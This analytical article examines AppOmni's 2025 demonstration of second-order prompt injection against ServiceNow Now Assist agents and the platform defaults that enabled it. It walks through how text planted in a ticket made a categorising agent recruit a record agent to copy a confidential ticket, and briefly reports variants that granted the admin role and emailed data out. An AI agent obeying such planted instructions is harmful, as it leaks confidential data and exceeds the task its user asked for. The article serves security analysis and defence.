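# The ServiceNow Now Assist agent discovery exploit and the default settings behind it

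## How Now Assist agents work together

ServiceNow is an American software company. Organisations use its cloud platform to handle broken laptops, questions about leave, customer complaints, security alerts and similar requests. Now Assist, ServiceNow's family of generative AI products, includes AI agents that use a language model to carry out tasks on the platform. In November 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for such platforms, showed that text in an ordinary support ticket could make one Now Assist agent recruit another to copy confidential data, change records or send email. ServiceNow answered that the agents were working as intended. The fault could lie in the settings ServiceNow ships, in the way customers configure the product, or in letting agents act on anybody's text with a privileged employee's authority. Costello ran the attack on agents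 set up for the test. *AI Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry on the ServiceNow product, classes his report as research into a risk, not as an incident.

ServiceNow has changed its product names since the events of 2025, so reports from that year use older names than today's documentation. On 5 May ServiceNow (2026) introduced ServiceNow Otto, which combines Now Assist with the workplace assistant Moveworks and the company's AI Experience. ServiceNow said Otto would reach all its products over the following year. Many components were also renamed. For example, the former Now Assist Admin Console is now called the AI Admin Hub (ServiceNow, *AI Admin Hub release notes*, 2026).

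### Tickets and who may read them

TechTarget's *ServiceNow intros AI agent studio and orchestrator* lists ServiceNow products for IT support, human resources, customer service, security operations, risk and compliance, and field service. ServiceNow's customers include public bodies such as the City of Raleigh in North Carolina. Much of the work arrives as tickets. Each ticket is a record, or entry, in one of the platform's database tables. The relevant tickets here are incidents, which are reports that something has stopped working.

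ServiceNow's *Exploring Incident Management* (2025) explains that any user can log an incident and follow it until someone fixes the problem. The report may come in by email, phone or chat. The service desk then records who reported the problem and which service failed, gives the incident a category and a priority, passes it to the right group and closes it once the fix works. So the text in a ticket often comes from someone with very little access to the system and is read by people with much more.

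Tickets may contain details of a security breach or a colleague's medical leave, so organisations do not want every employee to read all of them. Administrators give each user one or more roles, and access control lists (ACLs) turn those roles into permissions. ServiceNow's *Explore Access Control Lists* (2026) describes four parts of an ACL: a decision type, which determines whether the rule allows access if its conditions are met or denies access unless they are met; the object it protects, such as a table or a field; an operation, such as reading or writing; and the conditions a user must meet. In one of the company's examples, a user can update an incident only if the user has the "itil" role and is logged in, and the incident is still open. To access a field, such as the description, a user must satisfy both the rule for the table and the rule for the field.

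A user who fails the read rule for a record cannot see it in forms or lists, or fetch it through an API. Such a rule can let an employee open their own ticket but not a colleague's. Whenever a session requests data, the platform checks the session's user and the requested record, but not what prompted the user to ask for it.

### Agents and tools

ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a set of language model instructions together with the tools to accomplish tasks. The instructions are written in ordinary prose. ServiceNow's *Example AI agent* reproduces the settings of the "Categorize ITSM incident AI agent" (IT service management) as a pattern for customers who want to write their own. This agent recommends a category, a subcategory and the hardware or software item concerned for each incident. It has a name, a one-sentence description of its job, a role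 that begins by describing the model as an expert in analysing incidents, and a list of steps.

A language model only produces text. To read or change anything on the platform, an agent needs a tool, which is a single capability that the platform runs when the model's output calls for it. *AI Agent tools*, a customer guide by ServiceNow employee Victor Chen, lists the kinds available. Record operations create, look up, update or delete records, while other tools run scripts, start automated workflows, or search the web or the organisation's own articles. The model selects and uses tools based on their names and descriptions. Whoever builds the agent also sets each tool's execution mode to either supervised, which makes the tool wait for a person's input before it acts, or autonomous, which lets it act without any.

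People reach the agents in two main places. Virtual Agent is the chat assistant for requesters, the people who want something done. The Now Assist panel, since renamed the ServiceNow Otto panel, is for fulfillers, the staff who handle those requests.

ServiceNow's *Agentic conversations in Virtual Agent* (2025) gives the example of an employee about to go on leave who asks for their expense report and the status of their IT ticket. The employee wants a summary of the report sent to one colleague and the ticket details sent to another. The system splits the request into separate tasks and works out which depend on which, whereas an older chatbot would have listed the matching functions and left the employee to choose. The status agent runs before the email agent, which needs its output. The system can choose only from agents that an administrator has attached to that assistant.

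Within each task, the model works in a loop. It writes down its next step, names a tool and the inputs for it, receives the result, and repeats. ServiceNow calls this a ReAct prompt, from "reasoning and acting". An error message that one customer pasted beneath ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) lists the parts as thought, observation, action reasoning and action inputs. Each pass adds to the text the model reads, and the result of a tool call, which might be the contents of a ticket, becomes part of that same text.

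Each tool call also needs an identity for the ACLs to check. In the Now Assist panel, that identity is the logged-in user, and the same goes for any operation inside the tool, according to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025). AppOmni says more generally that an agent runs with the privileges of the invoking user, the person who started the interaction, unless a customer configures it otherwise. If that user can read a ticket, so can the agent. This is sensible for everyday work because the agent doesn't give employees access to records they couldn't open themselves.

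### When one agent lacks a tool

In *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2025), ServiceNow advises customers to give each agent one specific, discrete task and the tools for it. An agent built this way will eventually get a request that it can complete only part of.

Customers can set in advance which agents work together. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI in Now Assist for ITSM* (2025) describes a ready-made workflow for sorting incidents, in which one agent categorises the incident, another identifies the service and equipment involved, and another links it to any major incident already under way. Agent discovery lets Now Assist find a second agent while a task is already running, even if no workflow joins the two.

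Suppose a service desk worker opens an incident about a failing remote connection and asks in the panel for a category and for the standard repair article to be attached to the ticket. The categorising agent reads the incident and proposes a category, but it has no tool for attaching articles. According to AppOmni, two components that work in the background then take over.

1. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the task. It carries information between agents and delegates work to them, rather as a manager would. One part of the request is still outstanding, so it needs an agent that can attach an article.
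2. The Orchestrator looks for one. It searches for the most suitable agent, but only among those that are "discoverable" (available for other agents to find) and that belong to the same team, the group of agents tied to the channel where the conversation began.
3. The second agent acts. A good match would be the "Record management AI agent", since the tools in ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* include one for attaching a knowledge article to a task, along with others for creating and updating records. It runs the tool for the same invoking user, the ACLs test that user's roles, and the article appears on the ticket.

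The service desk worker never mentioned the second agent and may not know it exists. AppOmni reports that most users, and even platform administrators, don't know about the two components behind the exchange.

The split between engine and Orchestrator is AppOmni's description. ServiceNow describes a wider role for the Orchestrator, which coordinates agents from start to finish using ReAct as its prompt. The behaviour is much the same in both accounts, with agents asking the Orchestrator for help when they run into difficulty. That passage is almost unchanged in ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026), the September 2026 version of the page, so the company still describes the design this way under the Otto name.

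Now Assist agents pass text to one another. ServiceNow tells customers that the language model transfers the data between agents and may alter it on the way, and suggests adding an instruction to transfer it exactly. The model writes the request to the second agent from whatever it has read so far, so a handover is less exact than one program calling another with fixed inputs.

Agent discovery appeals to companies mostly because it saves labour. ServiceNow offers thousands of prebuilt agents, and a customer with only ten of them has forty-five possible pairs. Building a workflow for each pair would be tedious, and most of the workflows would hardly ever run. Costello, who warns about the feature's risks, acknowledges that it reduces the need to build complex workflows. ServiceNow made it a selling point. In a blog post that ITOps Times quoted at the launch, the company wrote that "the real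 business value comes in orchestrating a team of AI agents".

The other way to avoid building workflows would be to give one agent every tool. ServiceNow discourages this for performance reasons, and its staff advise against putting more than fifteen tools and agents into one use case. Small agents that can call on each other avoid this limit. They also make it harder to judge what an agent can do from its own list of tools, because a request to a read-only agent may lead another agent to write data.

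### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as the same kind of text. Developers can put labels around the data or tell the model to ignore any commands in it, but these are also text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its assigned task.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and illustrates it with an example from recruitment. A company uses a model to score applicants' CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may well comply. The applicant has no access to the system and only needs to write something it will later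 process. Security researchers call this version indirect prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, because they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Vendors can still try to catch it, and ServiceNow has a filter for this called Now Assist Guardian (AI Guardian in the 2026 documentation).

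In second-order prompt injection, one person plants instructions that an AI agent reads later, while working for someone else. For example, an employee who can file tickets but cannot read anyone else's might file one with a plausible complaint, followed by instructions to any AI agent that reads the description. Nothing happens when the ticket is saved, because the instructions are then only text in a database field. The next day, a service desk worker asks an agent to categorise the ticket. The model's input now includes the agent's role and steps, the worker's request, and the employee's instructions. If the model follows those instructions, it does so in the service desk worker's session.

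AppOmni considers an agent particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than the invoking user filled in. Most agents that handle tickets would fit that description, since their job is to read what other people have written. The ACLs keep working throughout, but at every step they check the roles of the service desk worker and never those of the employee who wrote the sentences.

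## How the planted ticket turned one agent against another

Costello set up a small test of this situation with two users, two agents and two tickets. One user was an administrator. The other, acting as the attacker, could create tickets but not read anyone else's. One ticket, INC0000001, held text the attacker was not allowed to read, and the ACLs blocked the attacker from opening it directly. The attacker wrote the other ticket, INC0000002.

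The two agents were the categorising agent and the Record management AI agent (the "record agent" from here on). Both came ready-made from ServiceNow and appeared in the earlier example of the failing remote connection. The record agent has much wider access. According to AppOmni, it can read, create and update records in any table that descends from the platform's task table, which covers incidents and many other kinds of ticket.

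Costello put both agents on a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The attacker could therefore influence them only through the text of a ticket.

### The planted text

The attacker filed INC0000002 with instructions in its description field for any agent that might read it. Paraphrased, the attacker told the agent that before it could complete its original task, it had to read the description of INC0000001 and write what it found into the description of INC0000002. If the agent could not do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

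This text presents the theft as a step the agent has to complete before its normal work. The categorising agent already works under conditions of that kind. Under the instructions ServiceNow published for it in October 2025, it must not proceed until it has retrieved the incident's details, and it must always show its recommendation before it updates the record. It must also never ask the user for input, which makes sense in a product meant to save labour. The instructions include nothing about treating a ticket's description purely as information, or about what to do if a description contains orders.

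Costello's wording may have worked because it resembled the agent's own instructions, but this is a guess. He published no comparison with other wordings, and he tested earlier in 2025, so the agent he used may have had somewhat different instructions.

The permission to look for other agents had a more obvious role. ServiceNow's instructions for the categorising agent don't include rewriting descriptions, so it would probably have got stuck on its own. Agent discovery looks for a helper when an agent gets stuck, and the planted text was designed to cause that.

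### From a routine request to a leak

The exploit began only when the administrator asked for routine work on INC0000002. AppOmni does not quote the request, but it was presumably to categorise the incident, given the agent that received it. The table below reconstructs the sequence from AppOmni's account and ServiceNow's descriptions of the two agents. "Planted ticket" means INC0000002 and "confidential ticket" means INC0000001.

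| Step | Who acts | Whose permissions | Tool | Check that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File the planted ticket | Attacker | Attacker's | Ticket form | Attacker may create incidents |
| 2. Ask for routine work on it | Administrator | Administrator's | Chat channel | Administrator may use the channel and its agents |
| 3. Read the planted ticket | Categorising agent | Administrator's | Incident lookup | Administrator may read the planted ticket |
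| 4. Find a helper | Orchestrator | Administrator's | Agent discovery | Record agent is discoverable, on the same team and open to the administrator |
| 5. Read the confidential ticket | Record agent | Administrator's | Record lookup | Administrator may read the confidential ticket |
| 6. Copy its text into the planted ticket | Record agent | Administrator's | Record update | Administrator may update the planted ticket |
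| 7. Reopen the planted ticket | Attacker | Attacker's | Ticket form | Attacker may read their own ticket |

Step 5 is partly inference. The categorising agent can also look up incidents, so it might have read the confidential ticket itself and used the record agent only for the writing. The access check would have had the same result, because either agent would have read the ticket as the administrator.

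The last column lists two kinds of checks. The first kind controls who can start an agent. ServiceNow's *Use agentic AI in Now Assist for ITOM*, a guide to the IT operations products, lists ACLs and user identity as the controls for this. For the record agent, ServiceNow currently lists two roles for this kind of check, one of which is a general role for internal users. The second kind applies later, when a tool attempts to access a record. An administrator passes both kinds easily. The attacker is checked only when filing a ticket and when reading it back, and ordinary employees need to be able to do both.

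Every check in the table works as designed, but the attacker still ends up reading the confidential text. Nobody gives the attacker access to INC0000001. However, the administrator's session may read that ticket and write to INC0000002, which the attacker may read. Together, these three permissions let the confidential text reach the attacker. An ACL protects a record, but not text that a permitted session has copied from it to somewhere else.

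That path existed long before Now Assist. An administrator could always have copied the description from one ticket into another, and the ACLs would have allowed it. Organisations relied on the administrator's judgement, since someone who found a demand in a ticket to paste in a colleague's confidential report would ignore it or call the security team. In Costello's test, the administrator never got to make that decision because they only asked for help with a ticket, and a language model determined what that involved.

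The planted text was stored in the description of INC0000002, the same field the agent was instructed to update with the stolen text. If the agent replaced the field's contents, as the instruction implies, it also erased the planted text. Anyone who opened the ticket afterwards would find somebody else's confidential text, but not the instructions that had put it there. AppOmni doesn't discuss this side effect.

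An investigator would have to check the logs. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists separate tables for the messages in agent conversations, the plan of each execution and the tools that ran. Costello recommends comparing the original task with the tools that agents used for it. Here, the comparison would show that agents asked to sort a ticket had also looked up an unrelated ticket and rewritten a description.

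### An administrator role and an outgoing email

Costello reports two more serious outcomes, in much less detail. In one, he used more complex prompts to trick an agent into assigning roles, including admin, to a malicious user. That user could then open the confidential tickets directly, without the agents.

AppOmni doesn't name the agent or the tool involved. It was probably not the record agent as described above, because ServiceNow keeps role assignments in a separate table outside the task family. This is the most alarming of the three results, but it also has the most demanding conditions. The team must have included an agent with a tool that could write to the role assignment table, and the invoking user must have had the authority to grant the admin role, which an administrator has and a service desk worker normally doesn't.

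In the other test, Costello got an agent to email the contents of records out of the system. This worked on an instance with SMTP enabled, which let the platform send email, and it required an agent on the team with an email tool. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, based on an interview with Costello, paraphrases a blunter planted text than the one above. The text told any AI agent to ignore its instructions and email Costello sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it called on other agents to carry this out. AdExchanger's examples are an agent that could read customer records and one that could send email.

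Sending the stolen data by email makes the attack easier, because the attacker no longer has to log in and read a ticket to collect it. Many organisations also turn incoming emails into tickets, so an outsider with no ServiceNow account might in principle be able to plant the malicious text and receive the results. Costello doesn't report testing this, and the attacker in his main demonstration was a registered user.

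AppOmni says all three outcomes also require agent tools to run fully autonomously. If the record agent's update tool had been supervised, the administrator would have seen a proposal to overwrite a ticket's description and could have rejected it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the testing but did not prevent the attacks.

### The low-privileged party was a person

Several press accounts got the mechanism wrong. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes malicious low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones to steal data. Its example is a low-privileged "Workflow Triage Agent" that passes a task to a higher-privileged "Data Retrieval Agent", which then sends customer information to an outside address. Neither agent appears in AppOmni's report. CyberMaterial also describes a low-privilege agent recruiting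 a privileged one, then correctly adds that agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because if both agents run as the same user, neither has privileges that the other lacks.

A low-privileged user wrote INC0000002, but the administrator started the interaction in Costello's demonstration, so both agents ran with the administrator's permissions. The agents had different tools. Because the administrator's permissions covered every step, the categorising agent could have carried out the whole theft alone if it had had a tool for updating descriptions. If a junior employee had triggered the trap, recruiting the record agent would not have given access to a ticket that the employee couldn't read.

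AppOmni is partly to blame for the confusion, because its conclusion warns about "offloading tasks from low-privileged agents to more powerful ones". "Powerful" is a fair description of an agent with more tools, but "low-privileged" suggests a difference in permissions that the demonstration didn't involve. The Hacker News avoided the problem by describing a benign agent that recruits "a more potent agent". CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* correctly attributed the low privileges to users who plant text that higher-privileged users' agents later process.

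The TechRadar version could happen under other settings. A customer can have an agent run under a dedicated account with its own roles, so two agents might have quite different permissions. AppOmni reports no test of this setup.

Mistaking Costello's attack for one in which a weak agent borrows a strong agent's permissions leads to the wrong remedy. ServiceNow could stop that kind of attack by comparing the two agents' permissions at the handover and refusing any request from an agent with lower permissions to one with higher permissions. But the two agents in Costello's attack had identical permissions, so this check would let the request through.

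### How much one demonstration can show

The report is good evidence that the attack is possible. Costello names the agents, describes the two users' access, gives the gist of the planted text and identifies the ticket where the stolen text appeared. A customer with a test instance could try to reproduce the main result in an afternoon. According to AdExchanger, he also demonstrated the behaviour to ServiceNow's security team before publishing. ServiceNow had a strong reason to point out any mistake, but it told him that the system was operating as designed. It disagreed about what to call the behaviour but did not dispute that it occurs.

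AppOmni doesn't report the attack's success rate or the number of attempts. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a published success could be one of two attempts or one of two hundred. For the admin role, the remark about more complex prompts suggests that simpler ones had failed, or at least that Costello didn't expect them to work.

A low success rate would offer only modest protection, because an attacker can easily file many tickets. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted ticket works one time in twenty and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who gets fifty such tickets in front of an agent then has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But each additional ticket also gives the service desk another chance to read one, and a failed attempt leaves the planted text in the description under the attacker's name.

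It is also unclear which language model Costello attacked. AppOmni says customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM, which AppOmni calls the default, and a model from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. But ServiceNow's October 2025 reference lists Azure OpenAI as the default provider for AI agents. The two statements may refer to different settings or releases, but neither shows which model Costello used. Customers can now also choose models from Google and Anthropic. Some models resist planted instructions better than others, so a result from an unnamed model in 2025 is a poor guide to how often the same ticket would succeed against today's models.

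The test was also simpler than an attack on a working service desk would be. Costello knew the number of the ticket he wanted. A real attacker could guess valid numbers, since they run in sequence, but would not know which tickets contained anything worth stealing. AppOmni describes just two agents on the channel, so the Orchestrator had few to choose from. With thirty agents, it might pick the wrong one, or one with tools even more useful to the attacker.

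Most people who ask an agent to sort incidents are service desk workers, who have narrower access than an administrator. The copying attack should still work through them, since they can usually read and update incidents, but it could reach only the tickets they can open.

AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the findings. On 19 November 2025, the day Costello published them, the company announced AgentGuard, a product it said would stop these attacks (AppOmni, 2025). Existing customers got it at no extra cost, but it was plainly meant to make AppOmni's platform more attractive to the 8,400 organisations that the company says use ServiceNow. This is common in security research and doesn't make the demonstration any less real, but it is a reason to be careful with the adjectives used to describe the attack, and with any suggestion that such attacks are already under way.

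### Replications and attacks on customers

As of December 2026, nobody outside AppOmni appears to have published a replication. Most of the coverage, including the articles above, retells Costello's post, so the number of articles doesn't strengthen the evidence.

The nearest thing to independent support comes from ServiceNow itself. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports an interview that the company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to Analytics India Magazine. Casey said that in 2025 ServiceNow's own security testers got an AI agent to change employees' salaries. The agent was meant for routine HR requests, but it had access to a function that could write to the compensation database, and nothing stopped it from using that function when the testers prompted it in the right way.

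Cross's account confirms that hostile instructions could get a ServiceNow agent to change sensitive records, and it comes from a company with no reason to exaggerate the problem. It doesn't confirm the rest of Costello's attack, because the single agent Cross describes already had the dangerous function and didn't need to recruit another. Cross also doesn't say whether the testers planted their text in a record or typed it into the chat.

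No public report describes a real attacker using agent discovery against a ServiceNow customer, though two marketing pages suggest that this has happened. An AppOmni product blog says that Costello revealed "real-world attacks targeting AI agents in ServiceNow", but his research post describes only his own tests. The security vendor Aviatrix calls the matter an "incident" that allowed malicious actors to copy and remove company data, but identifies no victim.

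The agent discovery exploit is easy to confuse with CVE-2025-12420, a separate ServiceNow flaw that AppOmni also discovered. That flaw let an attacker without an account impersonate a legitimate user. ServiceNow patched most of the instances it hosts on 30 October 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That statement does not apply to agent discovery, although CyberScoop reported both findings in one article.

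ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform Now Exploited* relays reports that attackers were exploiting a ServiceNow flaw in 2026. That flaw let attackers run their own code on the platform. It is an ordinary software vulnerability, unrelated to one agent recruiting another. ServiceNow said it had no information indicating that attackers had exploited its customers' instances.

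OffSeq's threat tracker entry, *Second order prompt injection attacks on ServiceNow Now Assist*, covers this attack, rates its severity as medium and lists no known exploits. But OffSeq drew on a Reddit discussion that linked to AppOmni's article in the first days after the article was published, so the entry mainly shows that nobody in that discussion knew of a case.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that the attack wasn't used than it would be for a cruder attack. A successful theft leaves log entries in which an administrator's session reads one ticket and updates another, which is routine activity. To notice it, someone would have to compare the tools that ran with the task the administrator had asked for, and few organisations had reason to do that before November 2025. Some can no longer check, because records of tool executions expire after 13 months, according to ServiceNow's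 2025 reference. Those from the summer and early autumn of 2025, when Costello's method was not yet public, have already expired.

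## Which settings were defaults and which were choices

Costello's attack needed several conditions at once, some created by ServiceNow's defaults and the rest by the customer's own staff. AppOmni's report describes the attack as "entirely enabled by controllable configurations", but it also names three settings behind agent discovery that were on by default. How much blame those defaults deserve depends on how far an attacker could have got if the customer had changed nothing.

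ServiceNow names its releases in alphabetical order. Its 2025 documentation covers Xanadu, Yokohama and Zurich. Australia came next, and Brazil is the current release. Each release has its own edition of the documentation, but the date on a page does not reliably show when its text was written. The Australia edition of ServiceNow's AI agents reference is marked 27 October 2025 but uses the Otto name, which dates from May 2026. The Zurich edition has the same date but lists settings for a feature that ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* assign to Zurich Patch 9, a later update. A default listed on one of these pages may therefore be from 2026 rather than 2025. AppOmni's post has a firm publication date, so it is better evidence for the settings it covers.

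### Model, team and discoverable status

Agent discovery works only with a language model that supports it. AppOmni says the default for agents' "conversational experiences" is Now LLM, while ServiceNow lists `azure_openai` as the default value of the `sn_aia.agent_llm_provider` property. According to AppOmni, both Now LLM and Azure OpenAI supported discovery in November 2025 without further setup, so either default would have allowed it.

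AppOmni's report lists "insecure Large Language Model (LLM) selection" among the configuration weaknesses, but this point is weak because the report names no model that a customer could have selected to avoid the problem. ServiceNow's *Now Assist in Virtual Agent release notes* show that Yokohama Patch 6 added Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as options. AppOmni mentions neither, so it is unclear whether agent discovery worked with them.

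The Orchestrator also searches only within a team. AppOmni reports that agents deployed to the same assistant (one configured chat experience, such as the default Virtual Agent) join the same team automatically, "often without users realizing it". ServiceNow's setup instructions help explain why. *Select channels and status for an AI agent* covers the step in which an administrator picks the assistants that may invoke an agent, but the Yokohama edition, dated four days after Costello published, doesn't mention that agents on the same assistant can then call on one another. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, for developers, discusses teams only for workflows, where the developer lists each member by hand. A reader of that guide could reasonably conclude that a team exists only if somebody creates it.

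Administrators had some notice, although ServiceNow didn't call the agents a team. In the Xanadu edition of its page on agentic conversations, dated May 2025, ServiceNow explained that the agents configured for an assistant become available to the Orchestrator, which can plan work across several of them.

AppOmni gives two examples of such an assistant. The default Virtual Agent fits ServiceNow's documentation, but the Now Assist Developer panel doesn't seem to. According to ServiceNow's notes for Yokohama Patch 6, that panel allows only topics (prepared conversations), not AI agents.

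AppOmni says that publishing an agent also marks it as discoverable by default, but ServiceNow's documentation seems to contradict this. In the July 2025 Zurich edition of the agentic conversations page, ServiceNow tells administrators that they "must manually enable agents to make them discoverable in Virtual Agent". ServiceNow kept this note in the March 2026 Australia edition, but it is missing from the Xanadu edition.

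The two accounts are probably compatible. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026) describes a manual step in which the administrator allows the agent in Virtual Agent and then selects "the assistants where the AI agent becomes discoverable". This step both publishes the agent to an assistant and makes it discoverable there, so an agent is not discoverable until somebody deploys it, but no further decision is needed after that. ServiceNow may also have changed the default between releases, as the Xanadu edition does not rule this out.

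The meaning of "discoverable" is a bigger problem. ServiceNow says a discoverable agent "is invoked when matched with a user's utterance", and its *Edit a chat assistant* defines the term almost the same way for everything an assistant can use. In both definitions, a person types a request and the platform finds an agent to handle it. In Costello's attack, the administrator's request led to the categorising agent, but that agent's work produced the request that led to the record agent.

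ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* documents this second route, in which a stuck agent turns to the Orchestrator, but doesn't connect it with the Discoverable switch. An administrator who relied on the definition would think the switch controlled only what users could ask for.

AppOmni's account implies that one switch governs both routes. If so, turning it off would stop other agents from recruiting the record agent, but it would also stop staff from reaching that agent by asking for it in chat. An administrator who wanted to keep chat access while blocking recruitment would have to put the record agent on an assistant of its own.

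A separate setting, External discoverable, controls access by agents from other vendors. It is off by default for the record agent, according to ServiceNow in August 2026, and for the agent described in ServiceNow's *Guardian settings viewer AI agent*. An administrator must therefore give permission before an outside agent can use either of them, while other ServiceNow agents on the same assistant don't need that permission.

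### Whose roles the agent holds

ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* (2026) describes two identities an agent can use. A dynamic user agent acts as the user who invokes it, with that user's roles, while an AI user agent acts as a dedicated account with its own roles. Dynamic user is the default. AppOmni described agents running with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, which shows that the same default applied in 2025.

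Switching the record agent to an AI user would not reliably stop the attack. If that account could not read INC0000001, the lookup would fail no matter who had started the task. But ServiceNow notes that an AI user's roles could allow more access than the invoking user has. With a broad account, the record agent could leak a confidential ticket even if a junior employee triggered the attack. The dynamic user setting would prevent that leak, so it is a better default than a broad shared account, but not than a narrow one. Customers can also keep the dynamic user setting and limit which roles the agent may use, which ServiceNow calls role masking.

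### What somebody had to set up

According to ServiceNow's *Add assets to a chat assistant*, an assistant starts with no AI agents or other assets, so Costello had to add both agents to the same assistant for his test. A customer could easily make the same choice, since both agents come ready-made and are useful to people who work on incidents.

ServiceNow has since begun to switch on some AI features for customers. The earliest took effect on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after Costello published, according to its Australia list. The Yokohama list in ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* includes four agents, but neither of the two in Costello's test. We therefore can't infer from the change how exposed customers were when he did his research.

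The assistant must also use agents. ServiceNow's *Use agentic support for a chat assistant* says that new customers' assistants have agent orchestration on by default, although an administrator can opt out. Existing customers who had kept agents off had to turn orchestration on themselves, and ServiceNow describes that step as irreversible.

Upgrading to Yokohama Patch 8 or later also made agentic AI the primary way Virtual Agent handled requests. The same patch added a property, on by default, that made Virtual Agent prioritize AI agents over help articles and prepared topics. ServiceNow removed the property in Patch 11. These settings made an ordinary request more likely to reach an agent, but they didn't determine what the agent could do next.

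A property called `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` can keep agents out of Virtual Agent. ServiceNow writes that it "determines AI agent discovery in Virtual Agent", but "discovery" here seems to mean whether a user's request reaches an agent at all. The default is `ROUTER_DECISION`, which presumably lets the platform decide for each request. If the property is set to `NEVER`, Virtual Agent answers questions without agents. That would stop Costello's attack in Virtual Agent, but it would also stop every legitimate use of agents there. It might have no effect in the Now Assist panel, which the property's description doesn't mention.

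Finally, a user with access to the confidential ticket had to ask an agent to work on the planted one. This is routine service desk work, not a setting. But builders can also add a trigger that starts an agent without a request when somebody creates a record. The *Building AI Agents Guide* includes an example workflow that starts whenever a new high-priority incident arrives. The workflow runs as the person assigned to the incident, or as a fixed account if nobody is assigned.

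With a trigger like that, filing the planted ticket could itself start the agents. AppOmni does not report testing this route, and the record agent has no triggers by default.

### Whether the tools waited for approval

AppOmni says the attack needs autonomous tools, so the most important fact about the defaults is which mode the record agent's update tool was in by default in 2025. That fact is missing from the public record.

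ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* defines the two modes, supervised and autonomous, for tools that read or write records. No ServiceNow document from 2025 appears to state which mode a new tool started in, or which modes ServiceNow chose for the record agent.

The 2026 developer documentation is clearer about new tools. ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, a reference for people who define agents in code, says the database column for a tool's execution mode defaults to "copilot". The other value is "autopilot", so the two evidently correspond to supervised and autonomous. The developer guide also gives "copilot" as the default for whole workflows. This suggests that ServiceNow now starts new tools in the safer, supervised mode. It may have done the same in 2025, but an undated page that was online in June 2026 doesn't establish that.

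Developers may not keep the safer mode for long, because people learning a system tend to copy its examples. The complete example in *AiAgent* defines a news-collecting agent with three tools and sets all of them to "autopilot", including one that creates database records.

The default mode for new tools wouldn't show which modes the record agent's tools use, because ServiceNow built that agent and set up its tools. The August 2026 description lists the tools without their modes, but it says that the agent shows the user a record and then makes changes "if the user approves".

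If the tools are in supervised mode, the platform enforces that approval by holding back the change until a person agrees. If the approval is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, enforcement depends on the model, and planted text may cause the model to skip the step. In Costello's test the record agent changed the planted ticket, so either the 2025 version had no approval step or the step failed to prevent the change.

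AppOmni doesn't report whether Costello changed the tools' execution modes before the test. It attributes the attack to "tool setup options and channel-specific defaults", which puts the tools among the options. Its list of settings that were on by default also leaves out autonomous execution, which it had good reason to include if that was a default. Both points suggest that somebody had to choose autonomous mode, but they are weak evidence. Anyone with an unmodified 2025 instance could settle this by checking the execution mode of each of the record agent's tools.

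The property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` can also remove supervision from many tools at once. AppOmni and ServiceNow agree that its default is false, and AppOmni notes that this keeps the safer configuration in place. They disagree about what happens when an administrator changes it to true.

According to AppOmni, when the property is on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. If an administrator let the record agent look up records freely but required approval for updates, turning on the property would remove that approval and make Costello's attack possible.

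ServiceNow describes the property as a setting that lets agentic workflows run fully autonomously by overriding "any non-automated tools in the agentic workflow". Its description doesn't require one of the tools to be autonomous already. The property's name supports ServiceNow's version, because `sn_aia_usecase` is the table where the platform stores agentic workflows. Costello's two agents found each other through discovery and had no workflow in common. If the property affects only workflows, turning it on might not have changed his test.

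Costello may have observed behaviour that ServiceNow's one-sentence description leaves out. Until someone publishes a test, administrators who rely on supervised tools should leave the property off, whichever description is accurate.

### Changing one condition at a time

The table shows Costello's ticket-copying attack with one condition changed and the others as they were in his test. "Administrator" here means whoever manages the customer's agents and assistants.

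| Condition | What it does | Value in 2025 | Who sets it | Does the attack survive a change to this alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supports discovery | Lets agents find other agents | Default: yes, for both models AppOmni names | Administrator picks the model | Yes, if the customer swaps one of those models for the other. No, with a model that lacks discovery |
| Agents share a team | Limits where the Orchestrator looks | Default: automatic on the same assistant | Administrator | No, unless the first agent's new team includes another with the right tools |
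| Record agent is discoverable | Lets the Orchestrator select it | Default: on once published, according to AppOmni | Administrator | No, unless another discoverable agent has the right tools |
| Agents run as dynamic user | Gives them the invoking user's roles | Default | Administrator | Depends on the roles of the replacement account |
| Assistant uses agents | Lets requests reach agents | On for new customers, varied for existing ones | Administrator | No |
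| Both agents are on one assistant | Makes them available together | Choice | Administrator | No |
| A user with access to the confidential ticket starts the task | Supplies the access | Ordinary use | The user | No, if the user can't read that ticket |
| Record agent's tools run autonomously | Removes the wait for approval | Unknown | ServiceNow for the ready-made agent, then the administrator | No, if a person sees the proposed update and rejects it |

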